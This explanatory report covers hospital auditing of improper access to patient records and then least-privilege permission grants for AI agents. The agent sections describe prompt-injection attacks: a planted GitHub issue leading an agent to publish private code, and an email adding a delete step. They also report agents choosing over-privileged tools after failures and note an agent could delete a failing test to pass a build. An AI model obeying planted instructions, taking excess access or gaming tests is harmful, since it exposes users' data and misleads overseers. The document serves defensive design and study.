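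Most of the 90% were repeat accesses, which the last template explains automatically. The other three templates explained only about 11% of users' first accesses to a patient's record. Part of the shortfall came from having only one week of logs and an incomplete set of appointments. Appointments also list the doctor but not the nurse who works alongside. Department lists helped less than they might have, because the hospital gave doctors and nurses in the same clinic different codes and medical students often changed departments.

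Fabbri and LeFevre therefore used the log to infer who worked with whom. Two users who open the same record are probably connected, but this is less likely if many other people opened it too. A record that *n* people opened adds 1/*n*² to the strength of the tie between any two of them, so a record with two readers adds 1/4 and a record with 100 readers adds 1/10,000. A clustering program then sorted the users into groups, one of which clearly matched the cancer centre. A patient's appointment with one member of a group could now explain another member's access to that patient's record, and the templates explained over 94% of accesses on the test day.

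An explained access may still be improper. To test for false explanations, the researchers mixed the real log with an equal number of invented accesses, each pairing a random user with a random patient. More than 90% of the first accesses that the group templates explained were real. But random pairs are easier to reject than real snooping, which is more likely to involve a colleague or a patient on the next ward. The snooper and the patient may well be linked through a group, making the access look innocent. The template for repeat accesses is even riskier, because a man's first look at his ex-wife's record would count as an explanation for every later one. A hospital should count a repeat access as explained only if the first one was.

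Unexplained accesses aren't usually improper, either. In the first version of the Michigan study, many came from radiology, pathology and pharmacy, whose staff rarely have appointments with patients, so the researchers later obtained data on scans, tests and medication orders. The 6% of Michigan's roughly 640,000 daily accesses left unexplained still amount to about 39,000 a day, too many for anyone to read. Links of this kind can clear most of the log, but reviewers need another way to choose among the rest.

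### Signs of a personal interest

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville flags accesses in which the user and the patient share a surname, a home address or a department, or live within half a mile of each other. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) examined 56 working days of its 2017 logs. Staff made about 192,000 accesses a day, counting each pair of user and patient once a day, and the rules flagged about 460 of them, or one in 400. A shared surname alone accounted for 43% of the alerts, and many of those must have been coincidences.

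A personal connection doesn't prove misuse, because people in a small town get treated by their neighbours. The access is much more suspicious if the reviewer also finds no link through the patient's care. If care links explained 94% of Vanderbilt's alerts, the share of all accesses they explained at Michigan, about 28 alerts a day would remain, few enough for someone to read them all. The true number would probably be higher, since the hospitals differ and care links explain snooping less often than ordinary work, but combining the two tests is clearly better than using either alone.

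These rules miss an ex-husband with a different surname and address, and anyone who opens records to sell them. To find such people, a hospital can look for unusual patterns, such as a children's doctor who opens the records of elderly patients. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data* (2026) describes a method from 2014 that works like a film recommendation service. It predicts which patients' records a user would open from what similar users open, and flags accesses that don't fit the prediction. The method ignored the time of day and where the user worked, both of which a human reviewer would want to know. Pattern detectors are also bad at catching someone like the UCLA specialist, because years of snooping become part of the user's normal pattern.

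Fabbri and LeFevre designed their explanations partly for patients. Patients would see a list of everyone who had opened their record, with a short reason beside each name, and could report any access that looked wrong. A complaint that names an employee deserves a full investigation even if no rule flagged the access, although the complaint may be mistaken.

In the end the reviewer usually has to ask the employee or their manager. The employee may have clicked on the wrong one of two patients called Maria Jansen, or may have taken a phone call that left no trace in any system. It is best to ask within days, while people still remember.

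### Why most alerts are false

Suppose staff open 100,000 records a day and 100 of those openings are improper. A detector catches 95% of the improper openings and wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900. It produces 95 true alerts and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of its alerts identify improper openings.

Catching more snoopers hardly changes the share of alerts that are false. A detector that caught all 100 snoopers would still be wrong in ten alerts out of eleven. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would help far more. It would leave about 100 false alerts and 95 true ones, so roughly half of the alerts would be real.

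The same calculation shows why published accuracy figures can mislead. If half of the openings in a test set were improper, this detector's alerts would be right 99% of the time. Yeng and colleagues tested several machine-learning methods on simulated hospital logs, and the highest share of correct alerts was 65.5% in one set-up and 99.8% in another. A hospital can't expect either figure on its own logs unless improper accesses are as common there as in the simulation.

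Now suppose the hospital also has an emergency override, which staff use 200 times a day, 20 of them improperly. At two minutes each, a privacy officer can review all 200 uses in under seven hours. One in ten is improper, a slightly higher share than among the detector's alerts, and the list is less than a fifth as long. In effect, the refusal on the screen has already separated the unusual openings from the ordinary ones, as the detector is meant to do. If the officer runs the detector on this list as well, it produces 19 true alerts and about two false ones.

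| What the hospital reviews | Entries a day | Improper ones among them | Share improper | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's alerts on all openings | 1,094 | 95 | 9% | 36 hours |
| Every override, where overrides are rare | 200 | 20 | 10% | 7 hours |
| Every override, where overrides are routine | 17,000 | 20 | 0.1% | 567 hours |

The last row uses the Norwegian figure of 17% of all accesses. If poorly fitting rules push 16,800 more proper openings through the override, the same 20 improper ones are hidden among 17,000 entries. The detector no longer solves this problem for the officer, because it would produce 19 true alerts and 170 false ones, about as bad as running it on the whole log.

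Even a perfect review of overrides finds only misuse that involved an override. The other 80 improper openings in the example came from people using their ordinary permissions, and finding them still depends on the links and rules described above.

### What it takes to deter a snooper

Review can't restore a patient's privacy, so much of its value lies in discouraging the next person. Let *c* be the chance that the hospital catches a snooper, *F* the penalty as the snooper sees it, and *G* what the snooper gains by looking. A calculating snooper is deterred if

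*c* × *F* > *G*.

The chance *c* is the chance that somebody reviews the access multiplied by the chance that they then recognise it as improper. At Haga, a patient's record had about a 1 in 4,750 chance of a routine check in a year. Even if the reviewer recognised every improper access, the penalty would have had to be more than 4,750 times the gain to deter improper access. If a look at a famous patient's record was worth an hour's pay to someone, the penalty would have had to be over two years' pay.

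Employers often try to raise the penalty first. *NHS Warns Staff Over Unauthorized Access to Patient Data* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Britain's health service told staff in July 2026 that they could go to prison for looking at records inappropriately. There were 16 prosecutions in a decade, so few staff will expect to be imprisoned. Raising *c* from 1% to 10% has the same effect in the formula as multiplying the penalty by ten, and also leads to catching more of the people who weren't deterred.

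Deterrence depends on how likely staff think they are to be caught. A hospital that reviews every override but never tells staff about the reviews will discourage little misuse. Each month, it could tell them how many accesses it reviewed and what happened to the people responsible for the improper ones, without naming anyone.

Harsh penalties can also deter honest staff from opening records in an emergency. A nurse who opens a collapsed stranger's record gains nothing personally. If she thinks there is even a small chance that a reviewer will misjudge her and end her career, her safest choice is to leave the record shut, which could seriously harm the stranger. Heavy penalties therefore need a review process that staff trust to recognise a real emergency.

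### Where to spend a limited number of reviews

The formula treats *c* as a single number, but a hospital can check some kinds of access more often than others, and snoopers can adapt. Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, model this as a game between an auditor and a potential violator. The auditor can't inspect everything, so the auditor chooses a probability of inspecting each target and a level of punishment, and announces both. The violator then picks whichever target offers the best return, or none. If the auditor inspects a target with probability *p*, and the punishment is *x*, the violator expects

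*p* × (*U*ₐ − *x*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*ᵤ,

where *U*ₐ is the value of a violation that the auditor inspects, before any punishment, and *U*ᵤ the value of one that escapes inspection. If the snooper keeps the whole benefit either way, both equal *G*, and the violation stops being worthwhile when *p* × *x* exceeds *G*, which is the deterrence condition again.

As a small example of the game, suppose staff open celebrities' records 50 times a day and colleagues' records 200 times. The penalty for snooping is 100 units, and the gain is 20 for a celebrity's record and 5 for a colleague's. To deter snooping, the hospital must check more than 20% of the celebrity openings and more than 5% of the others. The privacy officer has time for 22 checks.

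| How the officer spends 22 checks | Celebrity openings checked | Colleague openings checked | Where snooping still pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities first | 44% | 0% | Colleagues |
| Evenly across all 250 | 8.8% | 8.8% | Celebrities |
| Eleven on each group | 22% | 5.5% | Neither |

If reviewers always check the most serious category of alerts first, snoopers can infer that they are safe in all the others. Yan, Li and colleagues (2018) make this argument about Vanderbilt in *Get Your Workload in Order*. They counted more than 30,000 alerts there per working day, evidently under a wider set of rules than the four above. They propose checking the categories in random order and limiting the time spent on each, so that no category is ever completely safe for snoopers. Finding the best plan is computationally intractable in general, so they use a good approximation.

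The later Vanderbilt paper lists an expert's estimates of what snoopers gain and lose for each kind of alert. For a shared surname, a snooper gains 400 units if nobody checks and loses 2,000 if somebody does, so the chance of a check must exceed 400/2,400, or about 17%, to make snooping a losing bet. The same calculation for all seven kinds gives a total of about 72 checks a day out of 460 alerts. Yan and colleagues assumed a budget of 50. The amounts are guesses, but a hospital could use the method to estimate whether it needs slightly more reviewers or ten times as many.

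The same paper considers adding a warning, such as "Your access may be investigated. Would you like to proceed?" The system shows it after only some suspicious requests, and the reviewers concentrate on people who saw it and continued. Backing out is also recorded and makes a later access more likely to be checked, so a snooper can't simply retry until no warning appears. In simulations based on the real logs, this worked better for the auditor than checking without warnings.

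In Vanderbilt's logs, 18.6% of users who saw a warning gave up. Some of them were probably doing legitimate work and decided not to bother, so the figure can't be read as the share of snoopers deterred. The model counts it as a loss when legitimate users give up, and if that loss is large enough, the best strategy is to send no warnings.

Blocki and colleagues also model the harm that punishment does to the auditor, which grows with the penalty because a fearful workplace is less productive. They give an efficient method for finding a nearly optimal combination of checks and punishment. Their basic model has one inspector who can check any target. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) allows for several inspectors, some of whom lack the expertise or authority for certain cases. For instance, a ward manager may be the best judge of a nurse's accesses but have no standing to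 question a surgeon's.

All this assumes that snoopers know the audit policy and take it into account. *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games* (2011) points out that short-term contractors may know nothing about it, and offers a method that doesn't require the auditor to know the violator's incentives. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) models one auditor facing many people with different temptations, as in a real workforce, and notes that the best policy to commit to is already hard to calculate with two people. Hospitals can apply the main lesson without solving any of these games by checking every category, checking the tempting ones more often, and choosing individual cases at random.

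### The email-warning trial

*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports how real employees, rather than the calculating people in the models, responded when their employer told them it had noticed their unauthorized access.

Between January and July 2018, the monitoring system at a large American academic medical center flagged 444 employees for opening a patient's record without permission when they weren't treating that patient. The hospital emailed 219 of them on the night of the access, telling them that it had identified them as having opened a record without a known work-related purpose and that unauthorised access is a privacy violation. It did not contact the other 225. The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial was over, so that discipline would not affect the comparison.

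| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Further improper accesses | 4 | 326 |
| Further accesses to a different patient's record | 0 | 13 |

The hospital's warning emails cut the share of people who reoffended by 95%. They prevented one repeat offender for every two or three emails sent, and cost almost nothing. Of the 326 further accesses in the unwarned group, 88 came within ten days, so a hospital that waits for a monthly review will miss much of the benefit.

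The last two rows together show that 313 of the 326 repeats involved the same patient as the first offence. Unwarned employees mostly went back to a record they had already opened, so few of the accesses the emails prevented would have exposed a new victim. All 13 accesses to other patients' records were in the unwarned group, but one or two persistent employees could account for all of them.

This pattern suggests that the email could have worked in two ways, which the trial can't separate. The hospital forbids staff to open the records of relatives and friends without prior written authorisation, but someone who checks a sick parent's test results every few days may not realise that this is an offence, or may think that nobody minds. The email explains the rule to that person. It also raises *c* for staff who already knew the rule, because the hospital has just shown that it can spot an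 improper access within hours. If the email worked mainly by explaining the rule, it would do little to stop someone selling records.

It is also a trial at one hospital, and Culbertson worked for Protenus, a company that sells software for monitoring access to patient records. The paper calls the study a "nonrandomized controlled trial" but also states that the 219 employees were "randomly selected", without explaining how. If the hospital chose whom to warn, it might have picked the people least likely to reoffend. The methods section also describes an unrelated statistical test on hospitals' Medicaid costs, which appears to be left over from another paper. Still, only an extraordinary selection bias could produce a gap between 2% and 40% if the warnings had no effect, so the result is probably real even if its exact size is not reliable.

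The trial measured only whether people snooped again. Everyone in it had already snooped at least once, and the email went to people who had just learned that the hospital was watching, so the trial can't show whether announcing a monitoring system would stop people from snooping in the first place. A hospital could test that by introducing warnings on randomly chosen wards and comparing how many employees commit a first offence there and on the other wards.

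A hospital that copies the email should word it carefully. The researchers report that every access in the trial later proved to be a real breach, but with a detector like the one in the false-alarm calculation, ten of every eleven emails would go to innocent staff, who would soon learn to resent or ignore them. Unless its alerts are very accurate, the hospital should ask staff why they opened the record instead of accusing them, which would still let a snooper know that somebody noticed.

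### Why alerts go uninvestigated

In November 2026, England's National Data Guardian, Nicola Byrne, who advises on how health and care services use people's information, published the report "Confidentiality Matters". According to the National Data Guardian's *Understanding inappropriate access to health and care records by staff* (2026), the report draws on conversations and workshops with health professionals, specialists in information governance (the rules for handling personal data) and Caldicott Guardians, the senior staff responsible for protecting patients' confidentiality. The report identifies nine themes and deliberately makes no recommendations.

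The National Data Guardian's *The difficult reality of inappropriate access to health and care records* (2026), Byrne's own summary, describes organisations that have bought monitoring software but lack the staff to follow up its alerts, which takes time and expertise. Many cases come to light only when a patient complains or a colleague notices something odd, so organisations don't know the full extent of snooping.

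The report's contributors also described a disconnect between information-governance teams and human resources, which handle the same incidents under different frameworks and pressures. An information-governance officer may want to establish quickly what the employee saw and tell the patient. A personnel officer may want to hear the employee's side before anyone calls the access misconduct, treat the case consistently with earlier ones, and avoid losing a nurse whom the ward can't replace. These aims are all reasonable, but if nobody has decided how to reconcile them, a case can stall, or two employees who did the same thing can receive very different penalties.

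The summary relies on accounts from people who deal with the problem and gives no figures for how many alerts go unread or how often the two teams disagree. The accounts fit what happened at Haga and suggest that a hospital should work out how many alerts its staff can investigate before it buys software to produce more.

Byrne says the motives for improper access include curiosity, concern and malice, and argues against blaming a few "bad apples". A daughter who checks her mother's scan and a clerk who passes an address to a violent ex-partner have broken the same rule, but they don't deserve the same response. Byrne recalls a victim of deliberate misuse who got in touch after an organisation's initial response fell well short of what the harm warranted. The ICO tells health organisations to act proportionately, consider the effect on the patient and keep the patient informed.

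The two teams can avoid much of the friction by agreeing on a scale of responses before the next incident. The scale might begin with a conversation and retraining for a first offence motivated by concern for a relative, move to a formal warning for curiosity, and reserve dismissal and referral to the regulator for people who persist, pass information on or use a colleague's password. It should apply equally to all staff, from porters to physicians. Applying it requires evidence that the employee knew the rule, so *Stopping unlawful access to records guidance for IG professionals* tells organisations to keep records of staff training and test results. The agreement should also name one person who can close a case and set a deadline for closing it, so that employees don't leave before a decision, as dozens did at UCLA.

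## Turning an agent's declared subtask into a narrow grant

Hospitals review access to records afterwards largely because nobody can predict which records a clinician will need. An AI agent's work usually begins with a written request, so software may be able to work out which permissions the agent needs before it starts.

Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers keep each project's code in a *repository*. If the user connects it with an older type of access token that covers all their repositories, the agent can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach. To summarise the open issues (bug reports and requests) in one repository, it needs two read-only tools in that repository. If the user can reach 50 repositories and every tool works in all of them, the agent has about 2,000 combinations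 of tool and repository, and the task requires two of them.

The unneeded access is dangerous because anyone can write an issue in a public repository. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported attack in which an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token limited to reading that one public repository would have prevented this. But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build (the automated process that assembles and tests the program), which requires permission to change code, and the task after that might involve a different repository. A user who doesn't want to make a new token each time will probably choose the broad one.

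### Why grants for each task may suit agents

Tailoring permissions to each task is impractical for people. If an employee switches tasks 20 times a day and an administrator needs three minutes for each change, that employee takes up an hour of the administrator's day. People also rarely write down what they are about to do. As Noyan points out, however, an agent's task arrives as text that software can read, so working out the permissions takes a fraction of a second.

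However, the text may not be detailed enough. If the task is "Fix the failing build", the agent has to read the code and the error messages to find out which file is at fault. A grant that covered every possible fix would be nearly as broad as the old token, so it is better to size grants to a *declared subtask*, the piece of work stated in a request for access. The agent can first ask to read the code in one repository, then ask to change it once it has found the fault.

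### From a request to a credential

For the failing build, the whole process might run as follows:

1. The software that starts the agent registers it with the *issuer*, the component outside the agent that decides on grants, hands out credentials and withdraws them.
2. The user, another agent or the agent itself states the subtask, such as "read the code in repository A to find out why the build fails".
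3. A program works out the permissions that the subtask needs, in this case reading the contents of repository A.
4. The issuer checks those permissions against its limits.
5. The issuer creates a credential that covers only those permissions and soon expires.

An agent can register before it has any authority because identity and permission are separate. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is asking, from authorisation, which determines what they may do. In *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), an agent receives a session token when it registers but has no permissions until someone grants them. Later sessions begin with any permissions the user has made permanent.

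The agent should have its own identity rather than use its user's login, so that the log shows whether the user or the agent deleted a file. It also should not be able to register itself again whenever it likes. In the design by Parkinson and colleagues, the issuer opens a session only when the owner starts a task, and any helper agents share that session, so an agent can't discard its history by requesting a new identity.

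#### Checking the request

The issuer should check that the user is allowed to do the same thing personally. Otherwise the agent can become a *confused deputy*, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. If a clerk who may not see salaries asks an agent with payroll access to look them up, the issuer should refuse the grant. Surapani and colleagues add that the organisation running the agent may also forbid it from doing things the user is allowed to do.

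Some permissions are dangerous only in combination. Parkinson and colleagues would set a ceiling that stops an agent from combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change something. In the GitHub attack, the agent read a public issue, read private code, and then published the code. Under this ceiling, it could have read both but not published the code.

Narrow grants make this check harder, because the agent may ask for the three permissions one at a time, each for a believable subtask. Withdrawing the agent's permission to read private code does not remove code it has already read from its context, so the issuer must count everything the agent has had access to since the session began. Counting this way also blocks some legitimate jobs, such as moving private code into a public repository, unless the owner approves an exception.

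#### Making the credential

Some services can already create narrow credentials. A GitHub App, a program registered with GitHub, can obtain tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions. Where a service offers only broad credentials, the issuer can keep the credential and act as a go-between. In MiniScope, for example, the agent attaches its session token to each request, and a checker adds the user's real credential only if the session's permissions allow the request.

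An issuer can limit an agent only if the agent has no other way to get access. If the agent can read a password left in a configuration file, for example, it can bypass the issuer. Parkinson and colleagues call the absence of other routes their most demanding assumption, since tools often hold their own credentials, unknown to any issuer.

### Who states the subtask

The grant depends on the subtask statement, so an attacker who can influence the statement can influence the grant. The risk depends on what the writer of the statement has already read. In the table, an *orchestrator* is an agent that divides a task among other agents.

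| Who states the subtask | Advantage | How a planted instruction can get in |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Usually writes it before the agent has read anything | In text that the user pastes into the request |
| An orchestrator | Knows how it has divided the work | In anything it has read, including reports from other agents |
| The agent doing the work | Knows what it needs next | In any file, web page or message it has read |

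The user's statement is the safest, but not completely safe. Zhu and colleagues trust the user's instructions but not everything in the request, because a user who asks for a summary of a customer's message may paste in one that contains an attack. Noyan likewise warns that a classifier will grant too much if someone has tampered with the task description.

An orchestrator can give each helper a smaller grant than its own. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) points out that a single policy for the whole task can't do this. But the orchestrator may have read something malicious before writing the subtask. *MasDrift* (2026) describes two defences. One checks every action against a policy derived from the user's original request. The other passes that policy from agent to agent, and each agent may narrow it but never widen it.

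The agent doing the work is the most exposed to attack because it reads the most untrusted text. *Authority Is Not a String* cites a study in which attacks through such text succeeded up to 84% of the time against commercial coding tools. A hijacked agent can write a plausible request for access it should not have.

*Lingering Authority* (2026) describes PORTICO, a system that lets an agent request permissions without having to trust the agent. PORTICO starts from a contract that lists what the task may require. In one example, the agent has to copy a changed timeout setting from one file to another. The contract lists the second file as available on demand, so the agent can request it when it reaches that step. If the agent asks for an unrelated notes file, PORTICO refuses, however good the reason, because a request can only select a permission already in the contract.

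It is probably best if the user's request sets the outer limit and the agent's declared subtasks select permissions within it. If the user asks for a summary of one repository's issues, the issuer will refuse a hijacked agent's request for access to the private repositories. The protection is much weaker if the user asks the agent to "tidy up my projects", since almost any request would fall within that limit.

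### Noyan's test of task-based grants

In September 2026, Noyan published a test of how well software can work out permissions from the task alone. The test used 600 written tasks for an imaginary company with six departments, each task labelled with the permissions it needed from a list of 15. Noyan gave each permission a risk weight of 1, 2 or 3 units, so an agent holding all 15 had an exposure of 31 units.

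A permission had to pass three checks. The agent's department had to be allowed to have it, a classifier had to predict that the task needed it, and it could not complete a forbidden combination of permissions. The classifier was RoBERTa-large, a small language model that Noyan trained on 500 of the tasks. It estimated the probability that a task needed each permission, and riskier permissions needed a higher probability to pass. At the recommended setting, the thresholds were 0.8 for the riskiest permissions, 0.6 for the middle group and 0.4 for the least risky. The table shows the results on the other 100 tasks.

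| What limited the grant | Average exposure left | Exposure removed | Tasks missing a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31 units | 0% | 0% |
| Department limits | 22.35 units | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 4.89 units | 84.2% | 21% |
| Both | 4.85 units | 84.4% | 23% |

The comparison with "nothing" overstates the scheme's benefit, because few companies give every agent every permission. The classifier still removed 78% of the exposure that remained under the department limits, which many companies already have.

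The exposure figure also counts permissions that the classifier wrongly withheld, so an issuer that refused everything would score 100%, which makes the last column just as important. The 21% looks more serious when an agent divides its work. If each of five subtasks had an independent 21% chance of lacking a permission, there would be a 69% chance that at least one stalled, and the agent would then have to ask again or interrupt somebody.

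Before the experiments, Noyan set a standard for using the scheme to block access in a real company. It had to leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a needed permission, and its precision, the share of granted permissions that tasks needed, had to average at least 0.90. No setting met both conditions. At the recommended setting, RoBERTa-large reached a precision of 0.915 but left far too many tasks without a needed permission. With only 100 test tasks, the true share of such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 30%, which is above the 10% limit throughout.

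Noyan also tried two other classifiers. A simple method based on word frequencies left 43% of tasks without some access they needed. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic that saw only six examples, left 11% short but gave 42% unnecessary access, compared with 23% for RoBERTa-large at a similar setting. A company can choose an issuer that interrupts more work or one that grants more unnecessary access, but neither classifier avoided both problems.

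Some errors came from how the permissions were defined. Permission to read the database accounted for a third of the weighted over-granting, because it covered both harmless and confidential data. Splitting that permission by data sensitivity would probably help more than a better classifier. The missing permissions were spread across twelve types, so they have no similarly simple fix.

None of the classifier's narrow grants contained a forbidden combination, so the rules against those combinations had no effect on them. When Noyan applied the same rules to everything a department was allowed, they blocked 28 of the data department's 90 legitimate tasks. The department had both halves of a forbidden pair, but none of those tasks needed both. An issuer should therefore check for forbidden combinations in what the agent has received, rather than in what its role might permit.

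All 600 tasks were legitimate, and no agent carried them out. The test shows that software can estimate permissions fairly well from honest descriptions, but it did not measure how well the classifier performs on an attacker's description or how often an agent could have worked around a missing permission.

### Deriving permissions from a plan or a procedure

MiniScope starts from the agent's plan instead of the task description. The agent lists the operations it intends to perform, such as "list messages" and "read message", and a solver finds the smallest set of permissions that covers them. Many online services group their operations into *scopes*, which a user grants to an outside program through a standard called OAuth. The solver weights each scope by the number of operations it allows and looks for the covering set with the lowest total weight.

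Picking the narrowest scope for each operation separately can grant more access than choosing scopes for the whole plan. Suppose a plan contains operations A and B. One scope covers A and two other operations, a second covers B and two different ones, and a third covers A, B and two others. Choosing separately gives the agent the first two scopes, which cover six operations, while the third scope alone would cover the plan with four. Such overlap is common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations are available through more than one route.

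Zhu and colleagues tested the solver on invented requests for ten real services, including Gmail and Slack. The solver is designed to find the minimum, and it did, while commercial language models that chose the scopes themselves scored 70–83% for optimality and open models 20–34%. The whole system added only a few percent to the running time. But counting operations is a crude measure of risk, since a scope that allows one delete operation counts as less risky than a scope that allows ten read operations. Zhu and colleagues note that others can substitute a different measure.

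The solver also takes the plan as given. In one of the paper's examples, an email contains instructions to delete the message after replying and to add this step to the plan. The agent adds the step, and the solver correctly calculates that the agent now needs full access to the mailbox. The attack fails only because MiniScope asks the user, who sees a request to delete mail and refuses. Progent, a 2025 system that Parkinson and colleagues describe, has a similar safeguard. It narrows an agent's permissions automatically but widens them only with approval.

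Another approach is to train an orchestrator to give its helpers narrower access. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) uses *agent skills*, packages of written instructions that tell an agent how to do a type of job and which tools and files each step requires. The researchers turned skills into practice tasks, had a model carry them out with helpers, and trained other models on the 2,871 of 4,413 attempts that passed a check.

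In the larger of the two models, training raised the precision of tool permissions from 59.9% to 73.3% and that of file permissions from 35.4% to 59.5%. The model also completed 56.6% of tasks, up from 45.0%, so it wasn't simply granting less. In a task about a disputed land boundary, the original model gave the helper that examined satellite images a whole folder and three tools, while the trained model gave it three files and one tool. Much of the file access the trained model granted was still unnecessary, though, and nothing outside the model corrects a bad grant.

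For jobs that an agent repeats, an organisation can find out by experiment which permissions are needed. *Aletheia* (2026) runs a coding task with all the requested permissions, then runs it again with one permission removed. If the result still passes its tests, the task probably didn't need that permission. Checking 15 permissions this way takes 16 runs, which is reasonable for a weekly job but not for a single request.

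A task may have more than one smallest set of permissions. An agent that needs last month's report might find it in a shared folder or in the user's email, so it needs access to only one. If it has both, removing either does no harm, so a careless tester might remove both. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) argues that no standard rule determines which of these sets an agent should get, and recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. Most users would presumably prefer the shared folder, but a solver that counts operations can't account for that preference.

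### Whether agents ask for the right access

The issuer's job would be much easier if agents reliably asked for what they needed. In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do with AuthBench, a set of 120 realistic command-line tasks. A model sees the task and the computer's files, then writes a policy stating which files the agent may read, change or run. People reviewed the reference answers, and automatic tests checked whether the task still worked under the policy and whether an attack succeeded.

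Leading models often left out permissions the task needed and, in the same policy, included unnecessary or sensitive ones. Making a model more cautious or more generous therefore wouldn't solve the problem. Giving models more time to reason didn't solve it either, as each became more consistent in its own mistake, such as granting too much or too little.

Splitting the work into two steps helped. The model first worked through the task hypothetically and listed everything it might need, then checked each item and removed those it couldn't justify. Models that tended to grant too little improved by up to 15.8% on sensitive tasks, and attacks succeeded less often on every model tested. An issuer could require the same two steps, preferably with a different model doing the second.

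ToolPrivBench measures a related habit, choosing a more powerful tool than necessary. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 544 scenarios in areas such as databases, health care and computer infrastructure. Each scenario offered three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could do the job. For example, an agent that had to check a calendar could use a tool that read only the calendar or one that also opened email and files. Agents had up to five turns per scenario, and the ordinary tools sometimes failed for reasons unrelated to their privileges, such as a lost connection.

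Six of the 11 models used an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate at 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 all stayed below 10%.

Agents chose overly powerful tools much more often after ordinary tools failed. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only five scenarios, but switched to one after a single ordinary tool failed in 13 scenarios and after two failed in 35. The benchmark is strict, because it counts an agent as over-privileged even if it has tried two of the three ordinary tools, and a person might also try something else after two lost connections. But an agent that reacts this way would probably ask an issuer for broader access after a network fault, so the issuer should check whether the last failure was related to permissions.

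These models are no longer the newest, and later ones may do better. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) describes another benchmark, FORTIS, which found substantial over-privilege among ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The ten models made more mistakes when requests were incomplete or loosely worded, as real requests often are.

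Telling agents how powerful each tool is helps somewhat. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on the same 544 scenarios. Labels showing each tool's privilege cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant labels in the same format made no such difference. With most models, though, the labels mainly led agents to try ordinary tools first and use a powerful one after those failed. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege worked better, and in the best case raised the share of scenarios completed without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%.

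Training can do more to limit excess authority. Tu and Tu trained a small model on 1,500 tasks, penalising it whenever it used more authority than a task needed. On 500 new tasks, the share of attempts with excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%, and the model completed far more tasks safely. However, the new tasks resembled the training tasks in format, and Tu and Tu reported the best of three training runs. They conclude that training should supplement external controls, not replace them.

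### What a true declaration leaves open

Even an honest and accurate declaration doesn't guarantee that the agent will use the grant properly. Suppose an agent states that it will fix the failing build, and the issuer lets it change the code in one repository. The agent could correct the fault, or it could delete the test that fails. Either would make the build pass, using only the permission the subtask required. The issuer could forbid changes to tests, but sometimes the test needs fixing.

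More specific grants can reduce this problem. *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, criticises today's systems for authorising a type of operation, such as transferring money, when the user asked for a particular one, such as sending $100 to Bob. It proposes that the task authorise only that transfer. This works well when the request contains all the details, but less well for "pay the invoices that are due", because the agent has to read the invoices to learn the amounts, and one of them may be fraudulent. MiniScope isn't designed for this level of control, so a hijacked agent with permission to send email can still send a different message to a different person.

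The task itself may also be improper. If an employee asks an agent to email the customer list to a private address, a classifier can correctly predict that the job needs the customer database and external email, but it cannot determine whether the employee should be sending the list. One of Noyan's rules forbids that combination of permissions, but it exempts four of the six departments because their ordinary work requires both.

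## Approving, limiting and withdrawing an agent's grant

Software can estimate which permissions a subtask needs, but it often can't determine whether the user would want the agent to have them, so most agents ask the user. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys approval in 15 production systems and finds that most ask about one command or call at a time.

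By default, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code paused before running a command or changing a file and asked the user to approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic attributes this to *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to requests because they have to approve too many.

The 93% approval rate does not show that users were careless, because a user who checked every request perfectly would also approve 93% if that share were harmless. To measure how well people check, a tester has to slip in requests that they should refuse.

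Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command.

Tiredness explains only part of why reviewers miss dangerous commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so even fresh reviewers missed about five out of six. Some of the decline may also occur because people who click without reading are more likely to reach 50 prompts.

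The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and people may take more care with their own code. Anthropic also ran the study to support replacing the prompts. But real users don't seem much more willing to read them. By August 2026 they were approving 97% of prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work. Plans may be wrong more often than commands, but users evidently do object when asked about the whole job.

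### Sandboxes and automatic approvers

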